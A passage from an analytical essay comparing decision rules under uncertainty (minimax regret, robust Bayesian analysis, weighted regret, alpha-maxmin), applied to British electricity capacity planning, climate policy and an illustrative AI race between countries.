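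NESO's reply, *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, accepts that the balance between the least and most demanding scenarios determines the result and can produce false positives. But it defends the rule as the most practical available. Choosing by expected value would require probabilities for contentious questions such as future energy policy, and someone who wanted a particular line could argue for probabilities that justified it. Simulating thousands of futures was impractical because each run of NESO's cost model took about 50 minutes.

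The operator added two safeguards. A committee, with Ofgem as an observer, would review recommendations that were not clear-cut, and analysts would calculate how likely each scenario had to be for the investment to be worthwhile. This calculation is useful because it turns a recommendation into a claim people can dispute. In the 2016 capacity table, for example, buying 53.8 GW instead of 52.8 GW is worthwhile on average only if the probability of non-delivery is at least about 6 percent.

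This also shows that the operator could not avoid probabilities altogether. Officials who doubted a recommendation had to ask whether the implied odds were reasonable. That is a more sensible question than whether a scenario is "credible", which can only be answered yes or no.

### Weighted regret

In *Study of advanced modelling for network planning under uncertainty*, Mancarella, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise called least worst weighted regret, in which the planner multiplies each regret by a weight for its scenario and then picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The University of Melbourne team found that none of the system operators they surveyed around the world seemed to assign probabilities to scenarios. The team considered the unweighted rule adequate for a risk-averse planner, and thought the operator could add weights with very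 little change to its process.

They also argued that the ordinary rule already implicitly gives every scenario equal probability, which is wrong for the capacity decision. Under the exponential formula, a planner who considered only the two extreme scenarios and minimised expected cost would buy about 53.8 GW if the probability was 28 percent for non-delivery and 72 percent for a warm winter. At even odds, the planner would buy about 54.6 GW. The implied probabilities depend on the costs, and the scenarios between the extremes effectively have zero probability.

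Dent and colleagues reject weighted regret because they can find no theory in which the weights are probabilities. A planner would still have to make subjective judgements, but using numbers with no clear meaning. They add that lowering the weight on an extreme scenario has no effect until it is low enough for the scenario to drop out. That holds when there are only a few options. In the 2016 table, the choice stays at 53.8 GW until the weight on non-delivery falls below about 31 percent. If the planner can choose any amount, however, the choice declines gradually with the weight, as the panel's tests show.

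### Robust Bayesian analysis

In February 2025, two linked studies for NESO recommended replacing least worst regret in network planning with robust Bayesian analysis. The planner assigns probabilities to the scenarios, finds the option with the lowest expected cost, and then varies the probabilities and other assumptions. An option is robust if it stays best, or close to best, as these change. One study was the Edinburgh note, and the other, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, came from Frazer-Nash Consultancy and the same Edinburgh team. Stan Zachary worked on both studies and co-wrote the main theoretical criticism of least worst regret, so these verdicts are not independent.

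Palmer and colleagues scored four methods against criteria that NESO staff helped to weight. Ease of explanation had the largest weight, at 19 percent of the total. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and least worst regret second, ahead of info-gap analysis and stochastic optimisation.

They then tried the two leading methods on five possible network upgrades, which planners could combine in 32 ways. Least worst regret and robust Bayesian analysis both selected all five upgrades, the cheapest combination under 99.4 percent of the probability assignments tested in the Bayesian analysis. When they raised the cost of building all five by £10 million, or 0.04 percent, in one scenario, least worst regret dropped one upgrade.

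The most frequent winner under robust Bayesian analysis changed as well, which makes this weakness look less serious. The new winner was cheapest under only 57 percent of the assignments, so the planner could at least see that the decision was close. The choice between the two combinations also mattered little, because their typical expected regrets differed by less than £1 million on a total cost of about £25 billion.

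The percentages could mislead people. Palmer and colleagues suggest telling the public that there is, for example, "90% confidence" that an option is the best. But the figure is a share of the probability assignments that an analyst chose to test, not the chance that the option will turn out best. Counting simulated futures in Robust Decision Making has the same problem.

The two methods are also closer than the studies suggest. Suppose a planner considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the scenarios and wants the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest. An option's shortfall is largest when one scenario is certain, where it equals the ordinary regret, so the planner makes the minimax regret choice. Robust Bayesian analysis improves on minimax regret only if the planner can rule out some probabilities or treat some as more plausible than others.

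Anderson and Zachary suggest a modest way to do this. Planners could group extreme scenarios around a main one and assume that no extreme is more likely than its main scenario. They would then minimise the largest expected regret across all the probabilities that this assumption allows. Applied to the 2016 table, with the base case as the main scenario, this method still selects 53.8 GW. If planners also agreed that non-delivery was at most a fifth as likely as the base case, the choice would fall to 52.8 GW. Planners who cannot agree on exact probabilities might still agree on a limit like that.

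Dent and colleagues think planners understand the future of the electricity network well enough to assign explicit probabilities. Their argument is weaker where planners lack that understanding. They accept that deep uncertainty can require other methods, at least when events are hard to foresee and decision-makers cannot agree on probabilities.

The rule's supporters have a reasonable case even in electricity. Anderson and Zachary acknowledge that public decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular firms, and that a fixed procedure helps protect officials from accusations of favouritism. Anyone with the cost table can check the answer by subtraction, but explaining the rule is harder. Palmer and colleagues give the correct formula, but their written instructions subtract the wrong minimum, comparing an option with itself in other scenarios.

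### The premium since 2025

The operator has been relying less on least worst regret for the Capacity Market, though it still uses the rule. It now represents much of the uncertainty about demand and plant failures with probability distributions inside the base case, which leaves fewer separate scenarios for the rule to compare. In 2025 the operator began adding a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the rule's result for the year-ahead auction. Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported this as a way to keep the target as cautious as earlier ones.

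The operator added 0.4 GW again in 2026, for a year-ahead target of 5.0 GW for the winter of 2027/28. The panel accepted the figure but called the premium ad hoc. It asked the operator to explain how the method would become fully stochastic (based on probability distributions throughout) and to work with the government on a more formal approach to risk premiums. It also noted slow progress. In July, the energy minister accepted the 5.0 GW target and a total of 41.4 GW for 2030/31 (Shanks (2026), in *Security of Electricity Supply*).

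The premium undermines one of the main arguments for the rule. If officials adjust the answer until it is as cautious as previous decisions, the rule no longer determines how cautious to be. The panel proposes that the government reconsider its three-hour standard, since the government has repeatedly bought more security than the standard requires.

Both prices in the formula are more than ten years old. According to Drax's *Capacity Market auction prices continue declining as T-4 auction secures 40GW*, capacity for 2029/30 sold for £27.10 per kilowatt in March 2026, compared with £49 in the formula. With the shortage curves from the 2016 table, the lower price would raise the purchase by about 0.9 GW, more than twice the premium. Auction prices can be low because existing plants are cheap to keep open, so £27.10 may understate what new plants cost. A different value of lost load would also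 change the purchase.

Electricity planners can at least correct some of their mistakes. In July 2025 the government set a year-ahead target of 5.8 GW for 2026/27. It raised the target to 6.3 GW in February 2026 after new advice from NESO, the energy department confirmed (DESNZ 2026).

### Who pays for a mistake

The operator prepares the scenarios, and its interests favour caution. The 2026 panel says that a blackout would damage NESO's reputation somewhat, but that NESO "bears none of the costs of over-procurement", which consumers pay. The panel therefore presumes that any operator will tend to buy slightly too much. It says it has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position.

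Under minimax regret, an operator could act on this incentive without miscalculating anything, simply by including a somewhat worse scenario. Making the worst scenario 1 GW more pessimistic would add about 0.7 GW to the purchase. A security agency advising on an AI race could have a similar incentive if it expected more blame for letting a rival get ahead than for contributing to a shared disaster. It would then have reason to describe the loss from settling in more extreme terms than the loss from racing.

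The Panel of Technical Experts tries to limit the problem by challenging the operator's assumptions before the minister decides. Its first review, *EMR Panel's Final Report on National Grid's ECR*, disputed National Grid's view that Britain could not rely on any imports through its cables to other countries when supplies were short. The panel found the evidence for imports more persuasive and recommended counting on at least half of the cables' capacity.

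## Climate policy and the case for minimax regret

A planner deciding how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions does not know exactly how much warming those emissions will cause. Fast cuts waste money if the climate is less sensitive than feared, and slow cuts allow preventable damage. Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio have made probably the strongest practical case for using minimax regret on this problem.

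### The planning problem

*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) uses minimax regret because scientists have several credible climate models and no agreed way to weight them. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) adds a second unknown, the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which a planner reduces the weight of future costs. A loss a century from now counts for about 37 percent of the same loss today at a discount rate of 1 percent, but less than 0.1 percent at a rate of 7 percent.

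Economists disagree about the rate partly because they disagree about values. A standard formula is

δ = ρ + *ηg*

Here ρ measures how much less the planner cares about later generations, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. William Nordhaus used 3 percent for ρ and favoured modest early emissions cuts, while Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent and favoured rapid ones. Research can improve forecasts of growth, but it cannot show how much anyone ought to care about future generations.

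The planner chooses a path of emission cuts, *A*, to keep the total cost low:

cost = ∫ ½(α*A*² + β*T*²) e^(−δ*t*) d*t*

The first term is the cost of cutting emissions, and the second is the damage from warming, *T*. Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions. The six climate models in the study imply between 1.57°C and 2.44°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon.

DeCanio and colleagues combined these models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to get 42 scenarios. The 43 policy options were the best path for each scenario and making no cuts. Under the British Hadley model and a 1 percent rate, for example, the best path costs 3.51 percent of the present value of future world output. Making no cuts costs 42.02 percent, so its regret is 38.51 percentage points.

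### What decided the result

The path with the smallest maximum regret was the best one for a 2 percent rate and the French IPSL model, the second most sensitive of the six. These are some of the results for the middle values of α and β:

| Path | Largest regret (percent of future output) | Scenario in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Best for 1% and MIROC | 0.53 | 3%, GFDL |
| Best for 2% and IPSL | 0.27 | 1%, MIROC |
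| Best for 3% and IPSL | 0.92 | 1%, MIROC |
| Best for 7% and GFDL | 13.47 | 1%, MIROC |
| No cuts | 44.20 | 1%, MIROC |

Two scenarios determine which path wins. The winning path cuts emissions too little under a 1 percent discount rate and the Japanese MIROC model, the most sensitive, where its regret is 0.273, and too much under a 4 percent rate and the American GFDL model, the least sensitive, where its regret is 0.270.

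As with electricity capacity, the choice of extreme scenarios strongly affects the result. Removing the 5, 6 and 7 percent rates would not change which path the planner chooses, but removing the 1 percent rate would shift the choice to the path that is best for a 3 percent rate and the Hadley model. DeCanio and colleagues' finding that planners should use a rate of about 2 percent therefore depends heavily on where the list begins. They started it at 1 percent partly because their problem has no solution at zero.

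The finding is less sensitive to the costs. In all nine combinations of α and β that they tried, the winning path was one designed for a 2 percent rate. In seven of the nine, warming peaked below 2°C even if MIROC was right. These paths may still miss the Paris Agreement's target, because the model appears to count warming from its own starting date. One of the peaks is only 0.88°C, less than the world has already warmed since 1900. In the study's example path, the world also removes more carbon than it emits in the 22nd century, and DeCanio and colleagues call large-scale removal highly speculative.

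The regret of 44 for making no cuts is not a realistic estimate either. Under the Hadley model, warming without cuts eventually reaches 14.7°C, where the damage formula gives a yearly loss of almost twice the world's output. But the comparison between the 1, 2 and 3 percent paths does not rely on such temperatures.

### Why Manski prefers regret

Every path's present cost is highest when the discount rate is lowest and the climate is most sensitive. If the planner used minimax cost instead, they would therefore take the path that is best for 1 percent and MIROC, and the other 41 scenarios would have no influence. That path's largest regret is nearly twice the minimax-regret path's. MIROC predicts the same warming at every discount rate, so the 1 percent scenario ranks as the worst partly because a planner with that rate cares more about the distant future.

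In *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023), Manski mainly argues that a planner should compare each option with the best achievable outcome in each scenario, instead of looking only at the option's worst absolute outcome. An option with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every scenario, and its maximum regret is the most the planner could lose by not knowing which scenario is true. This argument develops Savage's complaint about Wald's pessimism, and Manski still objects to the "extreme conservatism" of maxmin in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026).

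He also values how regret treats errors. Medical researchers usually design trials so that a useless new treatment has a 5 percent chance of passing and a good one has a 10 to 20 percent chance of failing, however much harm each mistake would do. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that regret multiplies the chance of each mistake by the size of the loss. Regret gives no automatic preference to the existing treatment.

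DeCanio and colleagues also suggest that minimax regret could help people with different values agree. If some citizens favour a 1 percent discount rate and others 4 percent, the rule limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standard. This is attractive, but it requires a common scale for their losses, and the rule provides no basis for judging which scale is fair. The study measures each loss as a share of the present value of future output, discounted at the citizen's own rate. If output stayed constant, its present value would be four times as large at 1 percent as at 4 percent. A planner who instead compared the present values of the losses themselves would choose a path designed for a 1 percent rate.

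Decision theory does not rank minimax regret above the other main rules, as Dominitz and Manski accept. The case for it therefore depends on what a planner should care about, and critics can dispute that without making a logical mistake.

### Whether a missed gain is a loss

The main dispute is whether to count gains that the chooser never had. In the earlier example, a country that might get 100 or 0 by racing refused, under minimax regret, any certain settlement worth less than 50. But a settlement worth 40 would guarantee the country 40, and if it is content with that, it seems to have little reason to risk catastrophe for dominance over others. The philosopher John Rawls defended maxmin partly for choosers like this, who care little about anything above the minimum they can guarantee themselves.

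A defender of minimax regret can reply that the payoffs are wrong. Regret over a missed gain depends on how much the country values that gain, and a country content with its share does not value a decisive lead at 100. If it values the lead at less than 80, it signs under minimax regret too.

This reply is arithmetically correct, but it requires the analyst to fill in the table according to how much the country values each outcome. An analyst who measures the lead in money or military power will exaggerate the regret of a country that cares little about having more of either.

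It does not fully answer the moral objection, though. Someone may want dominance very much and still believe they have no claim to it, or that imposing a risk of catastrophe on others is worse than forgoing a benefit. An analyst could lower the payoff from winning to reflect this, but the conclusion would then depend on the moral judgement, and minimax regret would add little.

The objection also applies to only part of the regret in the original racing table. Settling in scenario A leaves the country 80 worse off than racing, but some of that is real harm, because the rival ends up dominating the country. Suppose the country's present position is worth 50. Then 30 of the 80 is a loss from that position and 50 is a missed gain. If the country gives any value above 50 less than half weight in every scenario, it settles. A government that uses minimax regret to justify racing should therefore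 say how much of its case rests on fear of domination and how much on desire for a lead.

Climate policy doesn't test this objection well, because both kinds of mistake do harm. People pay for unnecessary emissions cuts, or they suffer damage that the planner could have prevented. The successful use of minimax regret in climate policy is therefore weaker evidence that it suits a decision with a large prize.

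### When regulators should plan for the worst

The American law professor Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle. But according to Farber's *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Institute for Law & AI, 2022), Sunstein has endorsed maxmin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep it sensible.

Sunstein limits the use of maxmin based on how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and how much the regulator gives up to avoid the worse one. He thinks maxmin makes most sense when the worst outcomes differ greatly, the options offer similar gains, and precaution does not itself cause very large losses. He also thinks regulators rarely know nothing at all about the probabilities.

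Artificial intelligence is one of his examples. He doubts that anyone can give a well-founded probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. But he expects that eliminating its worst outcomes would mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. So on his account, the possibility of an AI catastrophe isn't enough to justify maxmin.

These questions bring Sunstein closer to minimax regret than his endorsement of maxmin suggests. Suppose that allowing a new technology, compared with banning it, would gain $2 billion in the best case and lose $10 million in the worst. Under maxmin, the regulator bans it. Sunstein thinks a regulator might reasonably allow it, because the loss is small and the possible benefit is large. Under minimax regret, the regulator also allows it, because the largest possible regret is $10 million from allowing it and $2 billion from banning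 it.

In the racing table, the worst outcome of racing is only 20 below the worst outcome of settling, while settling could mean giving up 80, so Sunstein's questions give little support to maxmin. If loss of control were worth −200, the first difference would be 220, and both his approach and minimax regret would favour settling. But minimax regret weighs the two differences equally, whereas Sunstein is willing to accept some excessive precaution when the danger is a real catastrophe.

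Farber is also wary of maxmin, which he calls "a blunt tool" when precaution is expensive. He writes about Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance to federal agencies, which was still in use at the time. Under the circular, agencies that could not estimate probabilities were supposed to present a range of plausible scenarios, with any information about which was most likely, and to consider doing more research. Farber objects that it did not include instructions for constructing the scenarios or using the results. An agency could follow it and still give little attention to catastrophic outcomes.

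He does not think any single method has won. He recommends that agencies explain which method they used and why, and he sees particular promise in a rule called α-maxmin:

score = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a more pessimistic chooser. In the racing table, racing scores 100 − 100α and settling scores 60 − 40α, so the country settles if α is above two-thirds. Farber likes the rule because an elected official can understand α and defend it in public.

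He suggests thinking of α-maxmin as balancing regret over a disaster against regret over a missed opportunity. Strictly, it does not use regret, because each option's score depends only on its own payoffs. Adding the international ban to the racing table would therefore not change the order of racing and settling. The disadvantage is that α-maxmin does not compare options within the same scenario. If an unavoidable disaster gave every option the same worst payoff, the country would choose entirely by the best cases, even if settling were far better in every scenario except one.

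### From one planner to rival countries

In their climate study, DeCanio and colleagues assume one planner who chooses emissions for the whole world and counts everyone's costs. No such planner exists for the climate or for AI. They acknowledge that sharp disagreements about values may turn policy into a "non-cooperative political game", but still recommend minimax regret as a rule that people with different values might accept.

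Rival countries could use minimax regret to choose a treaty if they had already agreed to choose together. Suppose a mediator is considering two treaties. The first is worth 70 to the United States and 30 to China, and the second is worth 55 and 50. A country's regret for a treaty is the difference between that treaty's value to it and the value of its best option. The largest regret is 20 for the first treaty and 15 for the second, so the mediator picks the second. But if the United States adds a proposal worth 95 to itself and 5 to China, the largest regrets become 25 for the first treaty, 40 for the second and 45 for the new proposal, so the mediator picks the first. A country could therefore improve its share by making an extreme demand that nobody would accept.

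Even climate policy looks different if countries choose separately. Suppose each dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents between $2 and $8 of damage worldwide, and a country suffers a tenth of that damage. Spending the dollar dominates for a world planner. But a country that counts only its own payoffs gets back between 20 and 80 cents, so doing nothing dominates, and both maxmin and minimax regret select it.

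Manski points out this "scale problem" in his 2026 paper. A 2025 report for the US Department of Energy argued against regulating vehicle emissions because American action alone would have too little effect on the climate. Manski replies that the same fact could have led its writers to recommend global action, as the Paris Agreement does.

A country leading an AI race cannot say that its choice makes no difference, since its system might be the one that escapes control. In that respect, it has more reason to hold back than a country with a small share of world emissions. But it also has more to fear from holding back alone, because a rival that keeps racing might gain a decisive lead, while a rival that keeps burning coal gains a modest economic advantage. The rival can also respond to what the country does, whereas climate sensitivity does not depend on anyone's policy.

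The two problems also differ in how close the minimax regret choice comes to the best option. In the climate problem, the minimax regret path meets Savage's condition for using the rule, because it is never more than about 0.3 percent of future output worse than the best path, while some alternatives can fall short by more than 10 percent. In the racing table, the minimax regret choice can fall short by 60, and its only competitor by 80. A country that follows the rule there gets the option with the smaller maximum shortfall, but that option is not close to best in every case.
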